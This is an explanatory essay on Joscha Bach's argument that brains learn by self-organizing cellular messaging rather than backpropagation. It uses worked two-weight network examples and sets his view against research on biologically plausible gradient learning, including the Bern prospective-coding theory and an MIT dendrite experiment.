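# Joscha Bach on self-organizing learning in brains versus deep learning and backpropagation

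## How deep networks learn, and what Bach objects to

Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher, thinks that a brain learns by organizing itself from within, while a single procedure called backpropagation adjusts a deep neural network from outside. Other researchers hold that the brain computes something close to what backpropagation computes, through biologically plausible mechanisms.

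An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units that do arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable "weights", adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after applying a nonlinear function (one whose graph isn't a straight line), which lets many layers compute things that one layer can't. A deep network has many such layers between its input and output. The network stores what it learns in the weights.

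For a long time nobody had a good way to train the middle layers of a neural network. The leading idea in neuroscience was Donald Hebb's 1949 rule that the connection between two neurons strengthens when their activity is correlated. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* recounts that the rule explained some limited kinds of learning but gave neurons deep inside a network no direct information about errors at the output. Working out which connections were responsible for a good or bad result is called the credit assignment problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the backpropagation algorithm as a solution. Paul Werbos had independently described much the same idea in 1974.

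### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows how it works has one input, one middle unit and one output, in a row. A weight w1 joins the input to the middle unit, and a weight w2 joins the middle unit to the output. If the input is 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, the middle unit carries 0.5 and the output is w1·w2 = 1. Suppose the right answer, the target, is 2.

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the output is. That number is the loss, and a common choice is half the squared error:

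L = ½(output − target)² = ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5

The next step is to find how the loss responds to each weight. One way is to change each weight slightly and measure the loss again. Raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 lifts the output to 1.02 and lowers the loss to about 0.48. That is a drop of 0.02 for a change of 0.01, so the slope is about −2. The same change to w2 lowers the loss by only 0.005, a slope of about −0.5. Together, these slopes are the gradient. Trial and error works here, but it requires a separate run for every weight, and large models have billions of them.

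Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one forward pass and one backward pass. It starts at the output, where the error is 1 − 2 = −1. The weight w2 multiplied a signal of 0.5, so its slope is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Backpropagation then multiplies the output error by w2, which is 2, to get an error of −1 × 2 = −2 at the middle unit. The earlier weight, w1, multiplied the input, 1, so its slope is −2 × 1 = −2. Both slopes match those found by nudging.

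Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope for the weight being adjusted, and the learning rate η sets the step size. With η = 0.1, w1 rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and w2 from 2 to 2.05. The output becomes 1.435 and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.16. A second step reduces the loss to about 0.04. Training a real network takes an enormous number of such steps.

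Much of the later dispute is about the fact that the correction to w1 depends on the value of w2, a connection further on. Even the direction of the correction depends on it. If w2 were −2, the output would be −1 and the slope for w1 would be +6, so w1 would have to go down instead of up. Without information about what lies between a connection and the output, there is no way to determine whether to raise or lower its weight.

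### Why neuroscientists doubted that brains do this

Objections came almost at once. Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after his work on DNA, wrote in 1989 that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". The two-weight network shows what troubled him and others.

The error has to travel backwards through the network. In the example, the −1 at the output passes back through w2 to reach the middle unit, but a nerve fibre normally carries signals only from the sending cell to the receiving cell. The cortex has many connections from later areas to earlier ones, but these are separate fibres with their own strengths, and it is hard to see how they could deliver exactly the right error to the right cell.

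For the calculation to be correct, the feedback fibre would need a strength of 2, the same as w2, and would have to change to 2.05 when w2 did. Computational neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Daniel Yamins of Stanford University told Quanta Magazine that a neuron may have information about its own connection strengths, but not about those of another neuron. If the strengths don't match, learning can make the network worse. With a feedback strength of −1 instead of 2, the first step would lower w1 to 0.4 and raise the loss from 0.5 to about 0.7.

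Timing is another problem. A computer stores the middle unit's forward signal (0.5) and its error (−2) separately in memory and processes them in two phases. A neuron has no obvious second channel to keep the error apart from its ordinary activity, and new input keeps arriving while the correction comes through. Patterns that unfold over time, such as speech, make the problem harder because the usual method for learning them records the network's activity and replays it in reverse, as EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* explains.

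Someone also has to supply the target. Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience points out that the brain has no teacher to tell each neuron in the motor cortex whether it should be on or off.

All this is strong evidence that brains don't run backpropagation literally, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they follow a gradient in some other way. Several theories try to show how they could. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who works on such theories, acknowledges that backpropagation taken "to the letter" looks impossible for a brain.

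Backpropagation is also partly decentralized. Each correction in the example is the product of two numbers, the signal entering the connection and the error at its far end. A cell could do this multiplication. The hard part is getting the right error to the cell, and at present a computer program with access to every weight does this. The Bernstein Network, a German association for computational neuroscience, draws much the same contrast as Bach between most artificial networks, which depend on coordination from outside the network, and biological neurons, which work with signals from their immediate neighbours.

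### Batches and next words

Bach also objects to how engineers feed data to a network. They collect a large data set beforehand and process it in batches. The program computes the gradient for many examples and averages the results before changing the weights. In online learning, by contrast, a system learns from each experience as it arrives.

A second example for the two-weight network, with input 2 and target 1, shows one reason for averaging. With the original weights, the output is 2 and the loss is again 0.5. The step that cut the loss on the first example to 0.16 raises the loss on this one to about 1.75. If the program averages the two gradients first, the slopes are +1 for w1 and +0.25 for w2, the weights move to 0.4 and 1.975, and the mean loss over both examples falls from 0.5 to 0.45. No setting of the weights fits both examples perfectly, but the averaged step moves toward a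 compromise. A learner that takes experiences one at a time, in the order they happen, risks undoing what it learned earlier. Batches also make training faster, since chips can process many examples in parallel.

Backpropagation doesn't require batches, however. A program can apply the gradient after each example, as in the first step above. So Bach has two separate complaints, one about where a connection's correction comes from and one about when it comes, and either could be right without the other.

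Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by the same descent, with next-token prediction as the task. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might follow, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next:

L = −log p(next token | the text so far)

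If the text runs "the capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. The target is the next word in the text, so nobody has to label anything, which is a large part of why developers can train on so much text. According to the textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, backpropagation remains the only learning mechanism shown to produce powerful intelligence from experience, and none of the many proposed substitutes has displaced stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a sample of the data at each step.

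### Bach's work and his thesis

Bach came to these questions from the study of motivation. At Humboldt University in Berlin and the University of Osnabrück he built MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture, or computer model of how the parts of a mind work together. He based it on the Psi theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which needs drive thought. A Psi agent has bodily needs such as food and water, a social need for acceptance, and cognitive needs to reduce uncertainty and to be competent. When a need drifts from its target value, an urge arises in proportion to the gap. Meeting the need produces a pleasure signal, which strengthens the associations that led there. The learning signal thus comes from the agent's own condition rather than from answers supplied by an engineer, which anticipates Bach's later view. However, MicroPsi's builders still chose its drives and kinds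 of link in advance. Bach later held posts at the MIT Media Lab, Harvard and Intel Labs, and now leads the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), a nonprofit he founded. Jim Rutt, the institute's chairman emeritus, introduces him as founder, chairman and chief scientist in *EP 334 Worldviews*, an episode of Rutt's interview podcast. Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness* instead lists him as lead for vision and direction and as a board director. CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* describes consciousness as a functional pattern that one can specify, build and test, and includes self-organizing development in that pattern.

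Bach argues that a brain becomes able to learn because its cells, each a small agent, send one another messages about how to change. He also argues that backpropagation through many layers could not produce this ability in living tissue.

Bach states the second half most directly in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, a long conversation from 2023. He says that one cannot take a nervous system like ours and run the procedure over a hundred layers, because it "would not be stable on biological neurons". The transcript garbles the procedure's name, but he evidently means stochastic gradient descent with backpropagation. He does not say what would cause the instability, but the two-weight example suggests one possible source. In a chain of a hundred weights, the correction to the first is multiplied by the ninety-nine that follow. If each of those is 0.9, the error shrinks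 to about 0.00003 of its size on the way back; if each is 1.1, it grows more than twelve thousand times. Engineers use careful starting values and shortcuts between layers to keep such products from shrinking or growing too much. That might be harder to do with noisy cells, though this is a reading of his remark, and he offers no calculation or experiment for it.

In the same conversation, Bach says that language models do not learn in real time, since their training algorithms need data to be available in batches. He adds that real-time learning on machines has so far been slow and inefficient. He told Rutt that Waymo's driverless cars also train in batches on offline data and, unlike a person, learn no new skills while driving.

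Bach makes most of his case in interviews like these, and he hedges many of his main claims with "I suspect" or "probably", including the claim that neurons need rewards to become trainable. He does not argue that the present method must fail. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he did not know whether language models would become generally intelligent, but saw no proof that they could not. He called them "the only thing that works right now", but said he does not like them because they are inefficient, they use too much computation, and he thinks something more beautiful is possible.

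In *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness*, Bach (2025) explains that he founded the institute to find out how organisms grow minds and to recreate the process in simulation, not to build products. He has a similar reservation about this kind of self-organizing software, which he says may turn out to be "much slower than running transformers on nVidia chips". Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models.

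## Bach's account of learning in the brain

Bach's alternative to backpropagation starts with individual cells. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a brain organizes itself. In his account, each cell is an agent that communicates with the agents around it and keeps looking for solutions, and all the larger structure emerges from these exchanges.

Bach uses "agent" in a fairly broad sense that doesn't require thinking or feeling. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, he sorts things by what they control. A vortex in a bathtub keeps its shape by circulating, and a molecule springs back when squeezed, but both respond only to the present. A cell is an agent because it models possible futures and acts to remain stable in them.

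In his 2025 interview, Bach says he expects cells to do more than keep themselves alive, because any cell, not just a neuron, can send its neighbours messages that depend on conditions. If the cells share a way of using these messages, a tissue can in principle carry out any computation, so evolution should have produced ways to run software on it. This argument about what cells could do makes his picture plausible, but it doesn't show that neurons learn this way.

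His argument about wiring is better. He says the genome can't list all of a brain's connections, so it must work as a set of hints that bias how cells develop while they solve local problems together. The figures support this, since the human genome has about three billion letters and the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, or more than 30,000 per letter. The argument rules out a blueprint, but it doesn't favour self-organization over backpropagation, because the program that trains a large language model is also tiny compared with the network it produces.

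Bach also mentions experiments on mouse embryos in which researchers moved a piece of neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, to a different place. The piece took on the function of its new location. This is good evidence that cells get their roles from their surroundings, but it doesn't show how.

### Messages that teach a cell

Cells can respond to one another without learning anything useful. Bach thinks that a neuron "probably" needs a reward to become trainable. By reward he means an input that signals whether the cell has just done well or badly, and in which direction to change, without directly acting on its metabolism. Once a neuron has such an input, other cells can train it to compute.

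In 2020 he had described the reward differently. Every neuron, he said then, is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning one that learns by trial and error from rewards, and what it works for is food. It has to learn when to fire in order to get fed. In the later version, a message that is not food does the job. Bach doesn't reconcile the two, but it isn't hard to see how they might fit together. People work for money, which they can't eat, and Bach told Rutt that money is an "artificial kind of dopamine", a mechanism for allocating reward. (Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release widely and that helps to signal reward.)

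The message Bach describes has two parts, "good" or "bad" and a direction of change, and the direction is much harder to supply. A single "good" or "bad" signal can go to every cell at once, but the direction has to be right for the particular cell. As the two-weight network showed, the right direction depends on the connections further on, so the sender needs some information about them. Bach doesn't explain how the sender gets this information, and it is disputed whether such messages would amount to a gradient.

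Bach thinks some of the signals that neurons exchange are control messages, which cells use to manage other cells. For example, one neuron might pass on information about a sound while another affects how readily the first learns from it. He also suspects that many neighbouring cells that are not neurons take part in the brain's work, for instance by distributing rewards. This fits his view that all cells can exchange conditional messages, but he does not name a cell type or an experiment.

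### How many agents become one

If cells train other cells, something has to keep them from training one another toward conflicting goals. One example of what can go wrong is cancer, which Bach describes as an organism "playing a shorter game" than the body it lives in, in that the tumour grows, destroys the body and usually dies with it.

Bach thinks the cells need something like a government, which trains the members of a society "to speak the same language, to use a shared reward architecture", so that they act as one agent. A shared language lets a message mean the same thing to sender and receiver, and a shared reward gives each cell a reason to do what the whole needs. He suspects that consciousness also resembles government in that there tends to be only one in a given territory, and it spreads until messages take too long to reach the edge.

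This is consistent with his claim that no controller arranges the brain from outside, because Bach's government consists of the same cells that it governs and has to grow along with them. He rejects only external control. In 2020 he spoke of governments that impose loss functions on parts of the brain. He gave the example of faces, which most people get extra reward for looking at and so learn to tell apart in great detail. This brings him closer to deep learning than his contrast between it and the brain suggests, because a shared reward functions much like a loss. The remaining disagreement is about what computes the corrections and how they reach each cell.

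Levin, a biologist who studies how cells cooperate, gives an example from bacteria in the same conversation. Some bacteria form films in which the outer cells could take all the food and starve the inner ones. Waves of potassium pass through the film and synchronize the cells' metabolism so that all of them can eat. Levin credits this discovery to Gürol Süel's laboratory. The cells use electrical signals to resolve a conflict over food with no cell in charge, though this isn't yet a case of cells teaching one another a task.

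### Software that grows

Bach calls a mind software and means it literally, but he distinguishes software that people write from software that organizes itself. Programmers write software so that they can follow it step by step, and they rely on hardware that almost never makes mistakes. A computer that crashes from a stray error once in two years may be good enough. A mind has to run on neurons that get too hot, tired or hungry, and sometimes die, so it needs many layers of error correction. When a neuron fails, the mind can recruit another and train it to take over.

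Such software also has to grow into its finished form, as a tree grows from a seed or a new society from a small movement. Bach calls it a "second-order design", one that specifies what will grow into the final structure rather than the structure itself. Each stage has to work well enough to build the next.

The distinction is useful, but deep networks fall somewhere between the two kinds. Nobody writes their weights by hand, and many networks still work after engineers delete a fair share of their connections. But people do design the training procedure, which stays outside the network and doesn't change as the network learns. In a self-organizing system, the way it learns would have to develop too. Bach made a similar point in 2020 when he said the brain is probably a meta-learning system that finds out how to learn in each domain.

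### Consciousness as a way of making a mind coherent

Consciousness may be the brain's counterpart to the government in Bach's comparison. He points out that a sleepwalker may get up, open the fridge and make dinner, but can't give a sensible reason for doing so. He infers that consciousness is needed to make decisions and create a coherent agent, but not to carry out behaviour. He says a country can likewise run trains without a government, but may need one to build them.

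Bach observes that people who never wake up don't learn to move or to become persons, and suggests that consciousness might be part of a biological learning algorithm, "the simplest way to train a self-organizing system, maybe". The observation is weak support, since damage that keeps someone from waking can also destroy what they would need for learning. Talking to Rutt, he makes the same proposal "for the sake of the argument" and compares consciousness to the consensus algorithm of a blockchain, which lets many computers with copies of a ledger agree on who owns what. Likewise, brain regions that model different parts of the world have to make their models fit together.

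In the Thoughtforms conversation, Bach says he suspects that consciousness is "not a prediction error minimizer, but a coherence maximizer". A prediction error minimizer adjusts itself until its predictions match what it then observes, as a language model does with the next word. In Bach's picture, consciousness takes over a trainable but somewhat chaotic substrate and imposes an administration on it, until the whole acts as if it were a single agent.

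Fields, a researcher who draws on physics to study cognition, asked whether there was any operational difference between the two. Bach suspected there was, because a language model becomes almost coherent only in the limit, after training on the whole internet with an enormous amount of computation. Fields answered that most people aren't coherent all the time either. Bach attributed this to domestication, saying that humans evolved to be programmable and that many of them prefer conforming to those around them to being truthful. Others lack this limitation, he said, and on a better substrate they could do anything. Fields said that this would be interesting to test, but that no ethics board would allow it.

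Neither reply is sufficient. The first is about how much data and computation a system needs before it becomes coherent. Two systems could differ greatly in this and still pursue the same goal, because one has better built-in assumptions or a better architecture. To show an operational difference, Bach would need a case where the two goals lead a system to do different things with the same experience.

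Such a case is harder to find than it looks. Bach says that he has no tested formalization of coherence, but he thinks of it as minimizing constraint violations across models. Suppose that V(x) adds up the violations in an interpretation x of the world, with the serious ones counting for more. One can then define a probability for each interpretation that shrinks as the violations grow:

p(x) = e^(−V(x)) / Z

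Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

−log p(x) = V(x) + log Z

The left-hand side is the usual measure of surprise. If seeing a cup on the table violates constraints worth 1 and seeing a shadow there violates constraints worth 3, the cup is the more coherent interpretation and also the less surprising one, because it is about 7.4 times as probable. As long as the constraints stay fixed, maximizing coherence and minimizing surprise always favor the same interpretation. They can favor different ones when the constraints change, since a mind could become more coherent by dropping conflicting beliefs or ignoring awkward evidence. Bach's other formulation, maximizing the number of statements in working memory that are true at the same time, would at least penalize an empty mind, but it requires an account of what makes those statements true.

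The reply about domestication may well explain why people contradict themselves, but if coherent people count as evidence for the theory and incoherent people are explained as domesticated, it is hard to see what could count against it. Bach could have said instead that conformists maximize coherence with their group, which would fit his picture of government but make "coherence" an even broader term.

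Bach objects more strongly to the version of the rival view held by followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. They think living things minimize free energy, which is roughly a bound on surprise. Bach told Rutt that this might describe life in the limit, but that a person's desire for a cup of coffee or a life partner is better explained by their particular needs. This seems right, but wanting coffee isn't a matter of coherence either, so both theories need something like the drives Bach built into MicroPsi.

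### Relatives of the idea, and what they specify

Bach does not give a learning rule of his own in any of these interviews. He offers no formula for how much a connection should change when a message arrives, and no simulation in which cells of the kind he describes learn a task. Other researchers have been more specific, some of them decades before him.

A. Harry Klopf proposed self-interested neurons in a 1972 report for a US Air Force laboratory and developed the idea in his 1982 book *The Hedonistic Neuron*. The Chessprogramming wiki's *A. Harry Klopf* lists both works. In his theory, neurons seek excitation as pleasure and avoid inhibition as pain. When a neuron fires, the connections that helped make it fire briefly become eligible for change. They strengthen if reward follows and weaken if punishment does. Unlike Bach, Klopf specifies what counts as a reward and which connections should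 respond to it. His neurons also need no separate teaching channel, because reward arrives through their ordinary inputs.

Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, turned the idea into working algorithms. According to *Training spiking neural networks using reinforcement learning* (2020), he, Richard Sutton and Peter Brouwer built a network in 1981 in which a predictor sends reward signals to neuron-like elements, each of which adjusts itself. This is close to one cell managing others. Barto went on to study teams of such elements in a 1985 paper on "self-interested neuron-like computing elements", which *Coagent Networks* (2023) cites. *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) reports that Barto and P. Anandan showed such a team could learn from a single reward signal shared by all its members.

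The rule is simple. A unit with input x fires with probability p; let a be 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. After a success, its weight changes by

Δw = η(a − p)x

where η is again the step size. With x = 1, p = 0.5 and η = 0.1, a unit that fired raises its weight by 0.05 and becomes more likely to fire again. One that stayed silent lowers its weight by the same amount. After a failure, the unit moves a smaller step towards doing the opposite. It never has to know another unit's weight. If its firing does harm because of a negative connection further on, failures will follow and it will learn to keep quiet.

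Sharing one reward removes the need to send each cell its own direction, but it slows learning. If each of 100 units randomly adds 1 to the shared reward or subtracts 1, then for any one unit, the other 99 together produce fluctuations about ten times as large as its own effect, and averaging them out takes many trials. In a brain with billions of neurons, a single shared reward would be a very noisy learning signal. Bach's more specific messages would help if cells could produce them.

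Some researchers have given each unit its own reward. *Metabolic cost as an organizing principle for cooperative learning* (2012) assumes that a neuron maximizes a reward that depends on chemical signals and on its own incoming and outgoing spikes, so two neurons can get different rewards from the same chemical. In *Learning by Competition*, each unit instead tries to increase the strength of its outgoing connections, so it does well when the units downstream rely on it. Ott's *Giving Up Control* (2020) is the closest match to Bach's words. It models neurons as independent actors that compete with their neighbours for resources but must also cooperate for the organism to function.

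In *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (2018), Christoph von der Malsburg, a pioneer of the theory of neural self-organization, explains how order can arise without any reward. A connection makes two neurons more likely to fire together, which by Hebb's rule strengthens the connection further. Each neuron keeps its average activity constant, which stops this feedback from growing without limit. One connection is usually too weak to make a neuron fire, so routes that reach the same neuron at the same moment help one another. The limit on the neuron's total input also makes them compete, and those that are seldom active disappear. Models of this kind reproduce how nerve fibres from the eye form an orderly map in the brain.

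Here, coherence means how well the connections support one another within those limits, a definite meaning that Bach's account lacks. But nothing in the process favours a pattern because it is useful. Learning to play chess surely requires such a preference, though forming an orderly map of the eye may not.

The most detailed recent theory related to Bach's comes from Dmitri Chklovskii of the Flatiron Institute, whom Middlebrooks (2025) interviewed in *Dmitri Chklovskii outlines how single neurons may act as their own optimal feedback controllers*. Chklovskii thinks a neuron's output serves to steer the rest of the brain, and through it the neuron's own future input, towards a desired state. The neuron can't compute a model of everything its signals pass through, so it learns which output to send next directly from past pairs of outputs and inputs. To keep learning, it has to vary its output,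 which would give the brain's noise a purpose.

Chklovskii's group derived a learning rule from the requirement that such a loop stay stable, and it resembles one found in real neurons. A connection strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weakens if it fires just after. The weakening is puzzling, because a signal that arrives late can't have caused the receiving cell to fire. Chklovskii suggests that the receiving cell's spike travels round the loop and affects the sender. If so, connections in longer loops should respond to longer delays, and he points to cases in the cerebellum where the delay is around 100 milliseconds. *Spiking neurons as predictive controllers of linear systems* addresses the related problem of how to choose each spike so that it steers the system it acts on.

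Chklovskii also compares the brain to an economy, with rules that lead self-interested agents to serve a common goal. He admits that he doesn't know what the neurons' goals are, beyond stability, or how many controllers combine into a brain. Unlike Bach, he proposes an experiment. Researchers would block only the outgoing connections of one neuron, such as a cell in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a certain place. If the neuron merely processes its inputs, it should keep responding to the same place. If it is a controller that has lost its effect on the world, its responses should start to change, then recover when the researchers restore the connections.

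## Does the brain compute gradients after all?

In Bach's account, cells learn from the consequences of what they do. This is closer to gradient descent than it sounds, because a cell that makes small random changes and keeps the ones that help is estimating a gradient, though with a lot of noise. The case for something like backpropagation in the brain depends largely on how fast that noise grows as the network gets larger.

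### Reward as a noisy gradient

In the two-weight network, with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, the loss is 0.5 and the true slopes are −2 and −0.5. These slopes can be estimated without calculating them exactly. Both weights change slightly at random, and the only feedback is the resulting change in the loss. Dividing that change by the change in one weight gives an estimate of that weight's slope.

If w1 goes up by 0.01 and w2 goes down by 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.0148. The estimates are −1.48 for w1 and +1.48 for w2. The estimate for w2 has the wrong sign because both estimates use the total change in loss, and raising w1 lowered the loss by more than lowering w2 raised it. If both weights go up by 0.01 on the next trial, the loss falls by about 0.0248 and both estimates are −2.48. The averages over the two trials are −1.98 for w1 and −0.50 for w2, almost exactly the true gradient.

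Barto's reward-driven units work in the same way, with their random firing as the nudge. Take a unit with an input of 1 that fires half the time. Suppose the network succeeds on 80% of trials when the unit fires and on 40% when it stays silent, and that the unit learns only from successes. With the rule Δw = η(a − p)x, its weight changes on average by

η(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.1η

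If the unit's chance of firing follows the usual S-shaped logistic curve, the slope of the success rate with respect to the weight is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.4), which is also 0.1. So on average, the unit climbs the reward gradient by trial and error.

The trouble is how many trials the average takes. For small nudges of equal size, the estimate for one connection is approximately

gᵢ ± (the slopes of all the other connections, each with a random sign)

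where gᵢ is the slope it should find. For w2 this means −0.5 plus or minus 2, so half the estimates point the wrong way. With n connections of similar importance, the noise is about √(n − 1) times the signal, which is where the factor of ten for 100 units came from. Averaging over T trials shrinks it by a factor of √T, so it takes about as many trials as there are connections just to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. A network with a million connections would need about a million trials for one rough estimate of a gradient that backpropagation gets from one forward and one backward pass. Bigger nudges don't help, since they enlarge the noise along with the signal. Nudging cells instead of connections does help, because there are far fewer of them, but a human brain still has tens of billions.

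### The argument from efficiency

This is the main objection to learning from one shared reward, and the rival view builds on it. An animal can't repeat an experience a million times to find out which of its connections helped, so a large brain needs feedback specific to each cell or connection. The gradient is very useful feedback of this kind, and since better learning helps animals survive, evolution probably found a way to approximate it.

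*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) goes further and argues that the cortex learns by backpropagation itself, based partly on backpropagation's record in AI. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey that covers the alternatives, gives this some support. It finds that biologically plausible rules usually give up some performance, depth, generality or ability to scale, and that none yet matches backpropagation in all these respects.

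The first step of the argument seems strong, but the step from specific feedback to a gradient is weaker. One advantage of backpropagation listed in the survey is that it suits current hardware, which is not evidence about cells. Engineers have also spent decades designing networks that backpropagation trains well, and a brain may start with enough useful structure to get by with cruder corrections. Theorists have made a good deal of progress on the separate question of whether there was a workable approximation for evolution to find.

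### Errors as differences in activity

In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors suggest that a neuron may not need a separate channel for errors. They propose that feedback connections change the activity of the cells they reach, and that differences in this activity represent the error.

In the two-weight network, suppose feedback pulls the output a hundredth of the way towards its target, from 1 to 1.01. A feedback connection of strength 2 then raises the middle unit's activity from 0.5 to 0.52. Each weight changes in proportion to its input signal times the shift in the unit it feeds. To measure that shift, the cell only has to compare its own activity at two moments. The changes are 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for w1 and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for w2. Both have the right sign, and their ratio is four to one, as in the true gradient.

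The example still needs a feedback connection that matches w2, which is the weight transport problem. A group at the University of Bern thinks noise could solve it. According to EBRAINS, their 2024 study showed that cortical synapses, the connections between neurons, could learn to mirror one another locally by using random fluctuations in activity. In the example, a fluctuation of 0.1 in the middle unit's activity changes the output by 0.2, and a feedback connection that touches both cells could set its strength from that ratio. EBRAINS's *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks* describes further work by Bern researchers on the same problem, which also affects chips that imitate neurons.

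### Learning while the input keeps changing

Comparing activity at two moments is harder when new input keeps arriving, as it does in speech or movement. The Bern group's theory of learning through time, which appeared in Nature Communications in 2026, deals with this case. Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain*, start from the fact that a neuron's membrane smooths its input, so its voltage lags behind. But neurons can also respond to how fast their voltage is changing, which moves their output ahead again. For a voltage u and a time constant τ, the quantity

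u + τ du/dt

is roughly what u will be a time τ from now. If u is 1 and rising by 0.02 per millisecond, and τ is 10 milliseconds, the result is 1.2. The group calls this prospective coding, and points to known mechanisms for it, such as currents that slowly adapt to a neuron's activity.

Each model neuron has an error e, the gap between the voltage it is heading for and the voltage its inputs predict. The theory adds up half the squares of these gaps, together with a cost for wrong output, and calls the total an energy. The rules for activity and learning follow from this energy. Errors travel back through the feedback connections as in backpropagation, but each neuron also shifts them in time to undo the delay it introduced on the way forward. The error then lines up with the activity that caused it, and the weight from neuron j to neuron i changes continuously:

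dWᵢⱼ/dt = η eᵢ rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the sending neuron's activity. The formula uses the same product of error and incoming signal as ordinary backpropagation, and the theory reduces to ordinary backpropagation if the neurons add no net delay.

An exact calculation would need errors from the future, so the theory extrapolates from the present. The extrapolated errors have the right timing and sign but exaggerate fast fluctuations. *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (Brandt, Haider and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact method from a related energy and then modifies it to make every step local, which makes it easier to see where the approximation comes in.

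Ellenberger and colleagues compared their networks with standard ones trained with backpropagation, including gated recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), which carry a memory from one moment to the next. One task, MNIST-1D, is to sort noisy signals into ten classes, though only a quarter of each signal, at a random position, is informative. Another is to recognize spoken commands in one-second recordings.

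| Network | How it learns | MNIST-1D accuracy | Speech accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellenberger and colleagues | Online, local | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Plain multilayer network | Offline | 65.5% | 88.0% |
| Temporal convolutional network | Offline | 96.7% | 92.3% |
| GRU | Offline | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | Offline | – | 94.0% |

These are good results for a network that learns from a live stream without storing it. Imperfect feedback hardly changed performance as long as the feedback weights stayed within about 30 degrees of the forward ones. Noise in the neurons' activity did more damage, and a noise level of 10% cut accuracy by about 10%.

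However, the networks were small, with at most 42,000 adjustable numbers in the MNIST-1D comparison. The group tested networks of up to ten layers and found that performance declined slightly beyond six, which they attribute to overfitting. These tests don't settle Bach's claim that the procedure would be unstable over a hundred layers of biological neurons, though it isn't obvious that a brain needs a hundred. The model also uses smooth firing rates, whereas real neurons fire in spikes, which have no well-defined derivative. And the experimenters supplied the right answers in these tests, so the theory doesn't explain where a brain would get them.

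Still, no outside program has to read every weight here, and learning doesn't need batches or separate phases. Bach's two complaints about deep learning therefore don't rule out a brain that follows a gradient, and such a brain could also organize itself.

### What Bach's message has in common with a gradient

Bach's reward message indicates both whether a cell did well and which way it should change. A gradient also supplies a direction, and learning can work with the direction alone. In the two-weight network, both weights should go up. If each rises by 0.1, regardless of its slope, the output becomes 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.26 and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.27. If messages in the brain reliably point each cell towards a better result for the whole, the cells are descending a loss whether or not anything in the brain represents it.

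The remaining dispute is partly about where the message comes from. An error might pass back from the output through a chain of cells, as in the Bern theory, or a neighbouring cell might learn from its own experience what it needs from the recipient.

It also matters whether the messages serve one global objective. Suppose one unit adjusts w1 to increase the product w1·w2, while another adjusts w2 to decrease it. The first changes w1 in proportion to w2, and the second changes w2 in proportion to −w1. Each unit follows its own gradient, but together the two weights move in a circle, and gradient descent on a single loss could not produce both updates. Bach's "government" is supposed to prevent this kind of conflict.

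### Teaching signals in dendrites

An experiment at MIT gives the best evidence so far that individual neurons receive their own feedback. Such signals are hard to find because researchers usually don't know how a given neuron contributes to behaviour, so they can't tell which way it should change. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing what each neuron would do. The work appeared in Nature in February 2026.

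Researchers let eight or ten neurons in each mouse's cortex control the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of the neurons, chosen at random and called P+, turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other half, P−, turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got sugar water. All six mice learned the task, mainly by quieting the P− neurons while keeping the P+ neurons active.

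The team recorded from near each neuron's cell body and from its apical dendrite, a branch that reaches towards the surface of the cortex. In the Bern theory and several others, errors arrive at this dendrite. The team measured whether the dendrite's signal was larger or smaller than expected from the signal at the cell body. In all six mice, dendritic signals were relatively large in P+ neurons when the error was shrinking and in P− neurons when it was growing. A single broadcast signal should have affected both groups alike.

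The pattern held even among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods. This check was needed because the activity of P+ neurons reduces the error, so they could simply be more active when it shrinks. In a second set of mice, the researchers used light to activate cells that inhibit these dendrites, and the opposite signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

The signals were faint. A computer using the dendritic measure could tell successful from unsuccessful trials before the outcome 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. Blocking the dendrites also blocks whatever else they do. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the signals may partly reflect moment-to-moment computation rather than instructions for changing synapses. The dendrites tracked whether the error was rising or falling, not its size, which differs from classical backpropagation. It is also not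 known where the signals come from, or whether errors pass from one layer to the next.

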